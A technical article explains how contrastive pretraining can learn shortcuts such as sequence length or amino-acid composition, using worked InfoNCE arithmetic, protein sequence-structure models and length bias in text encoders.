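# Shortcut learning and data leakage in contrastive pretraining

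## How contrastive pretraining works and where shortcuts enter

Contrastive pretraining trains neural networks on inputs that come in pairs, such as a photograph and its caption, a video and its soundtrack, or a protein's sequence and its structure. It needs no labels beyond the pairing. The network learns to pick out, from a set of candidates, the one that belongs with a given input, and engineers then reuse it for other work, such as search or classification. A known weakness of the method is that two inputs that belong together often share something superficial, such as their length or the moment of recording, and a network can match pairs on that alone. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. They call it leakage when the information would be absent in real use and reached the network only through the data, the sampling or the network's own design. In both cases, a model can score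 very well in pretraining while its output reflects little of what the inputs contain.

### Two encoders and one loss

In contrastive pretraining on captioned photographs from the web, an image encoder turns each photograph into a vector, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns each caption into an embedding of the same size. Training adjusts both encoders on batches of N photograph-caption pairs so that each photograph's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's embedding and away from those of the other captions in the batch. A photograph and its own caption form a positive pair, and the other captions are its negatives.

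Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the image-text model CLIP in this way on 400 million pairs. To classify a new image, a user embeds the image and the names of the possible classes, then picks the class whose embedding is nearest to the image's. Such later uses, called downstream tasks, are the purpose of pretraining. The method is still in use. *Clipstral* (2026) describes an encoder for images, video and text that Mistral AI trained with the same loss on about 150,000 image-text pairs per step. *On Isotropy, Contextualization and Learning Dynamics of Contrastive-based Sentence Representation Learning* (Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed, 2022) explains that text encoders for search learn from pairs of documents in much the same way.

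The standard loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced under that name. For photograph i in a batch of N pairs it reads

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

$s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the embeddings of photograph i and caption j, usually the cosine of the angle between them, so $s_{ii}$ is the similarity of the true pair. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity count; CLIP started it at 0.07 and adjusted it during training. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the N similarities into probabilities that add up to one. The InfoNCE loss is the negative logarithm of the true partner's probability, which is the ordinary cross-entropy for choosing one of N answers.

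A batch of four pairs shows the arithmetic. The similarities below are invented, and the temperature is 0.1.

| Photograph | Caption: dog on a beach | Caption: dog in snow | Caption: red bus | Caption: bowl of soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog in snow | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Red bus | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Bowl of soup | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

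For the dog on the beach, dividing the similarities by the temperature gives 6, 3, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 403.4, 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 433.6. The true caption therefore gets a probability of 403.4/433.6, or 0.930, and the loss is −log 0.930 = 0.07. For the dog in snow, the beach caption scores higher than the true one, which gets a probability of only 0.262, so the loss is 1.34. The bus (probability 0.988) and the soup (0.973) add almost nothing, and the average loss over the four photographs is 0.36. CLIP also computes the loss in the other direction, from each caption to the four photographs, which gives 0.18 here, and takes the mean of the two, 0.27. Encoders that gave every pairing the same similarity would have a loss of log 4, or 1.39.

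### Matching accuracy and its chance level

A loss of 0.27 is hard to interpret at a glance, so papers usually report matching accuracy, the share of inputs whose true partner ranks first. This is usually called Recall@1, or R@1. Recall@K is the share whose partner ranks among the first K. In the example, the model ranks the correct caption first for three out of four photographs, so image-to-caption accuracy is 75%. Caption-to-image accuracy is 100%.

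Random guessing finds the right partner among N candidates with probability 1/N (K/N for Recall@K). That is 25% for four candidates and 0.003% for CLIP's training batches of 32,768. A matching score therefore means very little without the number of candidates. If each wrong caption independently had a 1% chance of outscoring the right one, the same pair of encoders would reach 97% accuracy among four candidates, 37% among a hundred and practically zero among a thousand. Real captions are not independent and the decline is usually gentler, but accuracy still falls as candidates are added.

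The difficulty of the negatives matters as much as their number. If the bus and the soup were replaced by two more dogs on beaches, the encoders would have to register breed, posture or weather. An early experiment by van den Oord and colleagues shows that the choice of negatives also changes what a model learns. Their network learned from speech by identifying which short stretch of sound came later in the same recording. In two of the runs, the negatives came only from other recordings. A simple classifier on top of the learned features named the speech sound correctly 57.3% of the time when those recordings were by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% when they were by the same speaker. This is probably because the network can rule out a different speaker's recording by voice alone, but has to use what is being said when all the recordings are of one person.

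### Why a trivial feature lowers the loss

The formula has no term for meaning. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the best possible score for a candidate is proportional to its probability given the input divided by its overall probability. Any feature that partners share and that varies from pair to pair changes this ratio, while a feature present in only one partner does not. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) derives that the optimum of the contrastive objective depends only on the factor common to both inputs. That factor may be the dog in the photograph or a serial number printed on the photograph and repeated in the caption.

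A cue needs to carry only a little information to lower the contrastive loss substantially. Suppose there are 1,024 pairs, and both partners in each pair always share a cue with 32 equally common values. Encoders that match on this cue alone narrow 1,024 candidates to about 33. The loss falls from 6.9 to about 3.5, halfway to zero, while matching accuracy is still only 3%. If partners also share a second, independent cue with 32 equally common values, encoders that use both cues reach 63% accuracy and a loss below 0.6 without using the content.

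Better optimisation cannot be relied on to prevent shortcut learning. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that, for any given feature, an encoder can reach the minimum of the InfoNCE loss whether it keeps or discards that feature. The proof rests on idealised assumptions, namely independent, uniformly distributed features and an unlimited number of negatives. They also trained 33 encoders with different settings on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors in identifying colour but more in identifying shape and texture.

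The gradient, the signal by which training changes the encoders, explains part of this. Robinson and colleagues show that the gradient for the embedding of the true partner has size (1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability that the softmax puts on that partner. In the table above, 1 − p is 0.738 for the dog in snow and 0.012 for the bus, so the gradient on the caption is about 64 times as large for the snow photograph. If a serial number had already brought every p close to one, all these gradients would be small, and the encoders would learn little about dogs and buses. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) adds that a network can come close to the lowest possible loss while discarding features, and then remain stuck there.

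Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, measured this effect using images whose features they controlled. They placed two handwritten digits on one canvas and trained a network to match two random crops of the same canvas. When the digits were the same size, a classifier on the learned features recognised either of them 98.7% of the time. When one digit was four times as wide and high, accuracy on the small one fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. A network trained with labels stayed at 99.0%. In another experiment, they attached a random number to each picture, the same in both copies. A few bits were enough to stop the network from learning anything useful about the picture, whereas a generative model, which has to reproduce its whole input, was barely affected. Larger batches are a poor remedy, because each additional bit leaves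 half as many other pictures in the batch with a matching number, so the batch would have to double to compensate.

Shortcuts can also appear late, after the encoders have learned the content. In radiology, for example, many reports fit many scans equally well. If m texts in a batch describe an image equally well, an encoder that responds only to meaning must give them equal probability, so its loss cannot fall below log m. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) shows that at this floor the only remaining gradient favours features that single out the paired text without describing the image any better. The loss keeps falling, but classification accuracy may decline. This is compatible with easy cues crowding out the content early in training, because a cue that is of little use at first can take over once the content can no longer lower the loss.

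### Shortcut, leakage and three routes

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts generally as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) give a more useful definition for pretraining in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, where a shortcut is an easily learned feature that minimises the contrastive loss but may not be enough for the evaluation task. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the task, so a speaker's voice is a shortcut for transcribing speech but the right feature for identifying speakers.

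*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how the data was collected, sampled or pre-processed. The relationship doesn't exist in the population the researchers want to study, so the measured performance is usually too high. For contrastive training, the definition must also cover the network itself, because its layers can carry information about the right answer. Leakage and shortcut learning overlap, but a shortcut can exist without leakage. For example, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, and a network may learn to detect the grass instead of the cows. That shortcut involves no leakage because it comes from a fact about cows.

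A cue can reach the encoders by three routes, one of which is the data itself. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and based its predictions largely on how common pneumonia was there. In paired data, the cue has to be present in both items of a pair, as when a protein's sequence and its structure have the same length.

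Sampling can create a cue that no single file contains. Nothing was wrong with the speech recordings that van den Oord and colleagues used; the voice identified the positive only because the positive came from the same speaker and the negatives came from others. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that if the rule for drawing positives always holds some underlying property fixed, encoders that distort the true relations among inputs can reach a lower loss than any that preserve them.

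The last route for shortcuts is the architecture. A layer that computes averages over a whole batch leaves traces of the other inputs in each embedding, and these may reveal which inputs were batched together. Architecture can also block a cue or compensate for weak sampling. In the image experiments of Zaliaduonis and colleagues, for example, the choice of encoder appeared to matter more when the positives varied less. Identifying the route first helps in choosing a repair, because cleaning the files does not remove a cue that comes from the sampler or a layer.

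### Why held-out validation misses a shared cue

Machine learning practitioners usually set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest and measure the score on the part set aside. This exposes a model that has memorised its training items, because memorisation does not help with new ones, but it does not expose a shortcut that also works on the held-out data. If captions throughout the collection repeat the serial numbers of their photographs, a model can match the numbers in the validation set too. Training and validation scores then rise together, just as they would if the model had learned to match captions to image content. A cue from sampling or architecture also goes undetected if validation uses the same sampler and the same layers in the same mode.

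Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example of shortcut learning. In their training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network classified new images with the same arrangement very well, but did no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both rules give identical answers on images with the original arrangement, so more of those images, whether used for training or testing, would not distinguish between them.

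Overlap between the training and test sets is a different fault from a shared cue, although both inflate the score. Kapoor and Narayanan list duplicates across the split, and different observations of one patient on both sides, separately from features that a model should not have had. Overlap means that some test items are not new, and the repair is to remove the duplicates or split by patient. That repair does not remove a shared cue, and a model may still depend on the cue entirely even when every test item is new. One of the networks that Bleeker and colleagues trained on captioned images with planted numbers had a perfect retrieval score on test data with the numbers and a score of zero without them.

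## Protein sequences and structures: matching by length

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Its sequence is a string of letters, one per residue, and its structure is a list of coordinates for the same residues. A protein with 231 letters in its sequence therefore has 231 residues in its structure. Most other proteins in a training batch have a different number, so two encoders that only counted residues could match many sequences to the right structures.

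Matching by length would defeat the purpose of the training. *S‐PLM* (Wang, Pourmirzaei and colleagues, 2024), for example, matches sequences with structures so that the sequence encoder learns structural information. Biologists can then use the encoder on proteins for which they have only the sequence. An encoder that only counted amino acids would give them no new information, because they can already get the length from the sequence.

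There appears to be no published first-hand account of a team that caught a protein model matching by length and corrected it. This section therefore argues only that the fault is possible. Simple arithmetic can show how it would work, and the published scores are compatible with it, but none of them proves that it happened.

### How length reaches the embedding

An encoder has to condense L residue vectors into one vector of fixed size, and length can survive this step in several ways. The most obvious is padding. Computers process a batch as a rectangular block, so software fills shorter sequences with blank tokens up to some common length T. If the encoder then averages over all T positions, the result is

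$$\frac{L}{T}\,\bar{r} + \left(1-\frac{L}{T}\right)b$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average residue vector and b is the vector for a blank. With T = 500, blanks make up 70% of the average for a protein of 150 residues and 40% for one of 300.

The protein's length may determine the size of the structure input. S-PLM represents a structure of L residues as a contact map, an L × L grid with one entry for each pair of residues. The entry is 1 at a distance of zero and declines to 0 at 22 ångströms. The grid's average value also depends on length. Neighbouring residues sit about 3.8 ångströms apart, so residues up to five places apart in the chain always have a non-zero entry. These entries form a band of 11L − 30 cells along the diagonal, which fills 10.7% of the grid for a protein of 100 residues but 5.4% for one of 200. Contacts between distant parts of the chain add to the total, but space limits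 how many neighbours each residue can have, so the filled share still tends to fall as proteins get longer.

Features that depend on position can also encode a protein's length. Suppose one component of each residue vector equals the residue's index divided by 1,000. Its average over a protein of L residues is (L + 1)/2,000, which is 0.1005 for 200 residues and 0.1010 for 201. Real position codes are more complex, but their averages usually vary with length too. The structure encoder in *Lightweight Contrastive Protein Structure-Sequence Transformation* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has a learned vector for every position, so it could encode length this way.

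A sequence encoder can also get length, less obviously, from attention, the core operation in most current encoders. Attention takes a weighted average over tokens, with weights from a softmax. ESM2, a widely used protein language model that is also S-PLM's sequence encoder, adds marker tokens at the start and end of each sequence. In a simplified case with one marker, if the marker and the L residues all have the same attention score, each gets a weight of 1/(L + 1). If the value being averaged is 1 for the marker and 0 for every residue, the output is 1/(L + 1), and later layers can recover L from it.

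The marker's weight differs by only about 0.00004 between 150 and 151 residues here, but training can enlarge this difference. If the marker's score is higher than the residues' by a, its weight becomes $e^a/(e^a+L)$. With $e^a$ = 150, one extra residue lowers the weight from 0.5000 to 0.4983, a change 38 times as large.

The two encoders can infer length from different features. A sequence encoder may use a marker token, and a structure encoder may use the density of the contact map. The loss only rewards them for placing sequences and structures of equal length close together, and the trained layers at the end of each encoder can convert one scale into the other.

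### Why masking the padding does not hide length

A common precaution is a padding mask, which excludes the blanks from attention and from the final average. The mask prevents the model from inferring the length L from the blanks, but the average of the position features and the density of the contact map still depend on L.

In attention, the padding mask can itself create the length cue. Without a mask, a marker that scores the same as every other token gets a weight of 1/(T + 1), which is identical for all proteins in the batch. With the mask, the softmax runs only over real tokens, so the weight becomes 1/(L + 1) and varies with protein length. This is useful in *Diffusion on language model encodings for protein sequence generation* (2024), where the generative model produced proteins of the wrong lengths when trained without a padding mask. The paper uses the mask to supply explicit length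 information.

Both encoders of S-PLM exclude padding from their averages, but the embeddings may still encode sequence length.

### The accuracy of length alone

The accuracy of a matcher that uses only length is simple to work out. Take a test with N proteins, in which each sequence has to find its structure among all N. If g proteins share a length, the matcher has to guess among g structures and gets on average one of the g sequences right, because each guess succeeds with probability 1/g. Every length that occurs in the test therefore contributes one correct match on average, and the expected accuracy is

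$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of distinct lengths}}{N}$$

Now suppose that each protein has one of M equally likely lengths. A particular length fails to occur among N proteins with probability $(1-1/M)^N$, so the expected number of distinct lengths is $M\left(1-(1-1/M)^N\right)$. Dividing by N gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{M}{N}\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^{N}\right)$$

The table applies this to 300 possible lengths. It also covers encoders that register length only in steps of 5 residues (60 values) or 50 residues (6 values). The candidate counts are batch sizes that published protein models use.

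| Candidates (N) | Chance | Exact length | Steps of 5 | Steps of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 98.8% | 94.4% | 57.6% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 96.9% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| 180 | 0.6% | 75.3% | 31.7% | 3.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 28.3% | 5.9% | 0.6% |

Matching by length alone identifies the right structure three times out of four among 180 candidates and 28% of the time among 1,024, which is almost 300 times chance. If all candidates have the same length, M is 1 and the formula gives 1/N, so length-matched negatives reduce the cue-only baseline to chance.

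The effect on training is just as large. In a batch of 180, encoders that gave equal probability to all structures of the right length and none to the others would have an average InfoNCE loss of about 0.37, against 5.19 for encoders that cannot tell any pairs apart. About 55% of the proteins would be the only ones of their length in the batch, and would therefore provide almost no further gradient. In a batch of 1,024, that share is only 3%. Larger batches therefore leave more gradient for learning the content, though the length cue still helps.

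Real protein lengths are not evenly distributed. *Interpreting alignment-free sequence comparison* (Swain and Vickers, 2022) lists the protein lengths of four species. Brewer's yeast proteins range from 17 to 4,911 residues, with a mean of 450 and a most common length of 359. Fruit fly proteins range from 11 to 22,949 residues, with a mean of 659 and a most common length of 468. There are far more than 300 possible lengths, but many proteins have similar, moderate lengths, while a few very long ones have a length that no other protein shares.

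If length l has probability $p_l$, the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_l \left(1-(1-p_l)^N\right)$$

For a given number of lengths, accuracy is highest when all lengths are equally likely, because an uneven distribution produces more ties. If half of the proteins shared 50 of the 300 lengths and the other half were spread over the remaining 250, accuracy would fall from 75% to 65% among 180 candidates and from 28% to 26% among 1,024.

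Truncation also produces ties. S-PLM cuts proteins longer than 512 residues to their first 512, in both the sequence and the contact map, so they all end up the same length. About 32% of the sequences in one of Wang and colleagues' evaluation benchmarks exceed that limit. If the same share of training proteins did, and the rest were spread evenly over 300 lengths, matching by length alone would be 72% accurate in a batch of 20 instead of 97%.

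For an actual test set, the baseline is the number of distinct lengths divided by the number of proteins. Calculating it requires no training and none of these assumptions.

### Two published matching scores

This baseline would be informative for ProtAlign, the model that Ranganath, Sami and colleagues trained in *PROTALIGN* (2026). ProtAlign combines ESM2 with the structure encoder of ProteinMPNN, a network for designing protein sequences. On each side, attention with a learned query pools the residue vectors into one embedding. The team trained the model in batches of 1,024 on sequences from PDBbind, a collection of proteins with experimentally determined structures.

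On 215 test proteins, the correct structure ranked first for 42.7% of sequences and in the top five for 99.1%, compared with 0.5% and 2.3% by chance. Ranganath and colleagues do not report a baseline that matches by length alone.

A coarse cue would produce a large gap between Recall@1 and Recall@5, like the one seen here. A model that can tell groups of proteins apart, but not the members of a group, often ranks the correct partner second or third and rarely lower than fifth. Matching by length would have this effect. With 215 proteins and 105 equally likely lengths, it would give a Recall@1 of 42.6% and a Recall@5 of about 98.8%, close to the reported figures.

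However, this resemblance is not evidence that ProtAlign matches by length. I chose 105 to fit the first score, and any other cue that sorts the proteins into about as many groups would fit equally well.

A simpler explanation is that PDBbind contains many nearly identical proteins. Ranganath and colleagues print four sequences from one cluster of their embedding map that differ in only a few places, and they argue that retrieving a close relative is still useful. Two of the four, with the database codes 3zso and 3zsx, are identical except that 3zso has one extra residue at the end. An encoder that responded perfectly to structure could hardly separate them, while an exact residue count would. The scores therefore don't show whether the model matches by length.

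Zheng and colleagues reported an even higher score for their model, a later version of which is called CCPL. They trained one version to match whole proteins and another to match individual residues, in batches of eight. The whole-protein version matched 100% of pairs on all five test sets.

How impressive this result is depends on the number of candidates, which the paper does not state. If proteins were spread evenly over 300 lengths and each were compared only with the others in a batch of eight, matching by length alone would be about 99% accurate. With the whole test set as candidates, it would be 95% accurate on the smallest set, which has 34 proteins, but only 2% accurate on the largest, which has about 15,000. A perfect score against all the candidates in the largest set would therefore rule out length as the sole cue.

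Their other results show that a perfect matching score is weak evidence of usefulness. On the 34-protein set, the residue version matched only about 31% of pairs, but it predicted which residues touch each other more accurately than the whole-protein version (74.9% against 68.2%). Zheng and colleagues also used both versions to design sequences for given protein backbones. On the main test set, the residue version recovered 50.8% of the original amino acids and the whole-protein version 50.1%, compared with 39.6% without pretraining. Pretraining clearly helped, but it also included a separate loss for predicting contacts, so the gain may not have come from the matching.

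### Checks that only partly test for length

Wang and colleagues sorted their 500 test proteins into length ranges and plotted the embeddings within each range. Sequences and structures of the same protein still lay close together, and they concluded that length did not influence the alignment.

This check makes crude matching by size less likely, but a range still contains many lengths. If the lengths of 25 proteins are drawn uniformly at random from a range of 100 values, matching by exact length finds the right partner 89% of the time. A stricter check would use candidates of exactly the same length and report the matching accuracy.

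Separate evidence suggests that S-PLM learned something about structure. Wang and colleagues measured how well its sequence embeddings separate the categories of CATH, a database that classifies proteins by shape. On their index of cluster separation, S-PLM scored around 300% higher than ESM2. The categories may differ in typical protein length, so a length-only score on the same test would make this result easier to interpret. On other tasks, when they adapted both models in the same way, S-PLM did better than ESM2 in 10 of 15 comparisons.

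In *Aligning large language models and geometric deep models for protein representation*, Shu, Duan and colleagues (2025) examined length directly, but they matched protein structures with written descriptions rather than with sequences. They computed the similarity between each protein's structure and text embeddings, then fitted a straight line to these scores as a function of sequence length. The slope was close to zero.

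That result means that long proteins align about as well as short ones, but it does not show whether length is why they align. An encoder pair that matched purely by length could still give every protein, long or short, a similarity of 0.9 with its own partner, and the slope would then be exactly zero.

Mismatched pairs can show whether ProtAlign matches by length. If it does, a sequence of 231 residues will be more similar to an unrelated structure of 232 residues than to one of 400. Ranganath and colleagues already plotted the similarity of every test sequence to every test structure. If ProtAlign relied on approximate length, sorting the rows and columns of such a plot by length would reveal a broad bright band along the diagonal.

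### Random cropping

A possible fix is to make the two inputs differ in length. Yanai, Axel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contrastive learning unites sequence and structure in a global representation*, though because they were interested in protein fragments, not because they were concerned about shortcuts. They trained their model, CLSS, on a million protein domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins. For each domain, the sequence encoder received a random continuous piece of the sequence, while the structure encoder received the whole structure. Each batch had 180 domains.

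Their sampling rule makes it possible to calculate how much of the length cue remains. It first draws a starting point at random and then draws a length between a minimum m and whatever is left of the sequence. A domain of length L therefore yields a piece of length $\ell$ with probability

$$P(\ell \mid L)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=\ell-m+1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}, \qquad n=L-m+1$$

The best guess based on length is the candidate for which the observed $\ell$ is most probable. Its accuracy among N candidates with lengths $L_1, \dots, L_N$ is

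$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell}\max_j P(\ell \mid L_j)$$

The length of a piece still gives some information, since a piece of 200 residues cannot come from a domain of 150. But for domains of 50 to 349 residues and a minimum piece of 10, the sum is at most about 1.8, so matching by length alone finds the right structure among 180 candidates about 1% of the time, compared with 75% for whole sequences and 0.6% by chance.

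Not every way of cropping removes the length cue. Taking a fixed fraction of every sequence, say half, would leave the cue almost intact, because half the length identifies the protein nearly as well as the full length. Cropping the sequence and the structure together does not help either. *PSC-CPI* (2024), a method for predicting how proteins bind to other compounds, cuts a random segment from the sequence and extracts the corresponding part of the structure. Whenever a segment is paired with its own substructure, the two have the same number of residues.

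*Protein Representation Learning by Geometric Structure Pretraining* (2022) matches different pieces of one structure with each other. According to the paper, very large pieces are so similar that the task becomes trivial. Very short pieces, though, may not contain enough of the protein to identify it.

Yanai and colleagues compared CLSS-sub, the version trained on random pieces of sequences, with CLSS-full, which they trained on whole sequences. They measured coherence as the overlap between a protein's nearest neighbours among the sequence embeddings and those among the structure embeddings. They also tested how accurately a sequence embedding's neighbours predict its label in SCOP, an expert classification of protein structures. The table gives the accuracies for the test split that separates proteins by structure. ESM2 is the model from which the CLSS sequence encoder started.

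| Model | Coherence | SCOP family | SCOP superfamily | SCOP fold | SCOP class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLSS-full | 65–89% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| CLSS-sub | 35–71% | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ESM2 | not applicable | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

CLSS-full did better on SCOP labels than CLSS-sub at every level, and also better than ESM2. This counts against the idea that whole-sequence training teaches only length, since a model in which length had crowded out the content should do poorly on these labels. The higher coherence is harder to interpret, because two encoders that both represented length would also agree more about which proteins are neighbours.

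The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because cropping also removes much of the content that identifies a domain, and because CLSS-sub was trained on pieces but tested on whole sequences from SCOP. Length may also help predict SCOP labels, if members of a family tend to have similar sizes. A cleaner experiment would train two models on whole sequences, one with ordinary negatives and one with negatives of the same length, and compare them on the same labels.

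CLSS-full did fail on fragments of 20 to 60 residues. Their embeddings occupied a separate region of the map and no longer reflected the expert classifications. A model that relied on length would behave like this, but so might any model that had never trained on fragments. ESM3 and ProstT5, which were not trained to match sequence embeddings to structure embeddings, had the same problem.

Matching individual residues is an alternative to cropping. In *Structure-Aligned Protein Language Model*, Chen, Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues (2025) trained a sequence encoder to pick out the structural embedding of each residue from those of all residues in the batch. A residue in a protein of 300 thus has 299 negatives from the same protein, so an encoder that used only the protein's length would find the right residue at most once in 300 attempts. Some positional cues could remain, since encoders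 that could determine both a residue's index and the protein's length could still match residue 57 of 231 without using its surroundings.

Another approach keeps whole proteins but makes the negatives harder. *BioCLIP* (Robinson, Atkinson and colleagues) combines a loss for whole chains with one for residues. InstaDeep, the company that developed the model, describes on its code page a sampler that can place similar sequences in the same batch. Similar sequences often have similar lengths, so this probably weakens the length cue, but only negatives of exactly the same length would remove it.

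### Amino-acid identities on the structure side

Besides revealing a protein's length, a structure file normally names the amino acid at each position, and a structure encoder may receive these names along with the coordinates. The model can then match a structure to its sequence by comparing two copies of the same amino acid sequence, without using the protein's shape.

The encoders would not need the order of the amino acids to match a sequence with its structure. Averaging over residues preserves the protein's composition, which is the share of each of the 20 amino acids. If all amino acids are equally common, the probability that two random sequences of 300 residues have identical compositions is about one in $10^{21}$. Related proteins have much more similar compositions than random sequences do, but composition would still identify most proteins far better than length does. Using negatives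 of the same length does not prevent this shortcut, because their compositions differ.

Whether this counts as leakage depends on the intended use. People searching a database of known structures usually have the amino-acid names too, but people designing a sequence for a new backbone do not, so a structure encoder that depended on the names would fail for them. A model such as S-PLM is meant to transfer structural information to the sequence encoder, and the names would let it reach a high matching score with little transfer.

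The remedy is to replace every amino-acid name on the structure side with the same neutral symbol. The side-chain atoms must also be removed, because their number and arrangement reveal the amino acid. For example, glycine has no beta carbon, so a file with real beta-carbon coordinates reveals every glycine. Zheng and colleagues use backbone atoms and calculate a virtual beta carbon for every residue, which avoids this. S-PLM's contact map contains only distances between alpha carbons, which every amino acid has.

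Masking removes only the direct copy of the sequence, so the sequence can still be partly predicted from the structure. The design model of Zheng and colleagues recovers about half of the amino acids from the backbone alone, because some amino acids suit a given shape better than others. The training is meant to teach the encoder this relationship, so masking should not remove it.

It also leaves the length untouched, so the two leaks need separate tests. *PIT-GCL* (2026) trains a model to predict which proteins interact. One ablation replaced each residue's learned sequence embedding with a fixed wave pattern that encodes only the residue's index. The model still reached an AUC of 0.906, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the task is different, this result doesn't show whether models match sequences to structures by length. But the same replacement in a matching experiment would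 remove the amino-acid identities and leave the number of residues available, so a high score could come from structure or from length.

### Length as a biological property

Length is a real property of proteins, so an encoder that captures it has arguably learned some biology. A chain of 60 residues cannot form the same folds as one of 600, and related proteins often have similar lengths. An embedding without information about length would probably be worse for some purposes.

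The objection holds for approximate length, but approximate length contributes little to the matching score. Among 180 candidates, knowing the length in steps of 50 residues gives 3% accuracy, while knowing it exactly gives 75%. Nearly all of the advantage comes from small differences in length, such as 231 versus 232 residues, which seldom matter biologically. The proteins 3zso and 3zsx differ in length by one residue, and a useful embedding should place them together.

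Too much weight on length can also hide real relationships. Swain and Vickers compared proteins across species using scores based on short stretches of sequence, and found that these scores can be much less effective at recognising related proteins when their lengths differ. An embedding dominated by length would have a similar weakness, since it would separate related proteins of different lengths and group unrelated proteins of the same length.

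If related proteins tend to have similar lengths, training batches with only same-length negatives contain more relatives, and the loss pushes their embeddings apart. Shu and colleagues describe this problem for related proteins in general and suspect that it also lowers the similarity of true pairs. A mixture of ordinary and same-length negatives may therefore be better for training. Testing with only same-length candidates avoids this problem because evaluation does not change the embeddings, but near-identical proteins should first be grouped so that confusing them does not count as an error.

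## Text encoders: document length as a signal of similarity

A protein's sequence and structure always have the same number of residues, but two texts with the same meaning can differ greatly in length. Length can still affect a text encoder in two ways. If the two texts in a positive pair tend to have similar lengths, the encoder can learn to use length as a cue for matching them. A trained encoder can also have a length bias, meaning that it rates texts as more or less similar because of their length, whether or not length helped it match pairs during training. The experiments on text mostly measure this bias.

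### Length as a cue in training pairs

SimCSE, a common method for training sentence encoders without labels, passes each sentence through the encoder twice with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and treats the two slightly different embeddings as a positive pair. Both copies have the same length, which the encoder can detect from position features, so length can serve as a cue for matching them. There is evidence that SimCSE models tend to rate sentences of similar length as closer in meaning. To address this, *ESimCSE*, a modified version of the method, repeats some words in one copy so that the two lengths differ.

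Length alone would correctly match 42% of these pairs in a batch of 64 sentences with 30 equally common lengths, according to the length-only formula for proteins, compared with 1.6% by chance. But the two copies also share every word, so an encoder could match them perfectly without using length. The bias in SimCSE's similarities suggests that the encoder used length to some extent, but it doesn't show how much of the matching depended on length.

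### Classifiers trained on texts whose length predicts the label

The strongest evidence that text encoders can rely on length comes from classification, where there are no pairs to match. *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks* (Baillargeon and Lamontagne, 2023) describes models meant to give early warning of very costly insurance claims. The files on these claims differ in length from those on ordinary claims, and the models learned to rely on that difference.

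To study this under controlled conditions, they altered public datasets. They kept only negative Yelp reviews longer than 127 tokens and positive ones shorter than that. They then trained RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, to classify reviews as positive or negative. They split the test reviews into those that followed the same rule and those that broke it. The model classified 100% of the first group correctly and 0% of the second. A model trained on the unaltered reviews scored 98.0% and 97.1% on the same two groups.

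On Amazon reviews and a question-answering dataset, accuracy was again 100% for texts that followed the rule and 0% for texts that broke it. On a task with three classes, accuracy on the texts that broke the rule was 13.3%, well below the 33% expected from guessing. Three other encoders, RoBERTa-large, Electra and BigBird, also misclassified almost all of the Yelp reviews that broke the rule.

Real classes rarely separate so cleanly by length, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne also varied how much the two length distributions overlapped. The table shows accuracy on Yelp reviews, rounded to whole percentages. The last two columns show accuracy on all test reviews after each of two corrections to the training data.

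| Overlap in length | All test reviews | Rule followed | Rule broken | Outlying lengths removed | Lengths altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (original) | 98 | 98 | 97 | – | – |
| 80% | 94 | 99 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 50% | 75 | 99 | 43 | 98 | 74 |
| 25% | 64 | 100 | 19 | 98 | 79 |
| 0% | 56 | 100 | 0 | not possible | 69 |

Even at 80% overlap, accuracy on the reviews that broke the rule was ten points lower than on the others. Deleting every training review whose length occurred in only one class was the better of two corrections. It restored normal accuracy even when little data remained, probably because RoBERTa had already learned language well in pretraining. The other correction used words filled in by a language model to lengthen short reviews and shorten long ones. It helped when the overlap was small, but lowered accuracy at 80%. All these figures come from single training runs.

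Another experiment trained one part of RoBERTa at a time to find where the network holds length information. Training only the initial token and position vectors had almost no effect. Training only the attention layers reproduced the scores of 100% and 0%. Training only the final classification layer gave 98% on reviews that followed the rule and 51% on those that broke it, so RoBERTa's output must have carried usable length information before the model was trained on these reviews.

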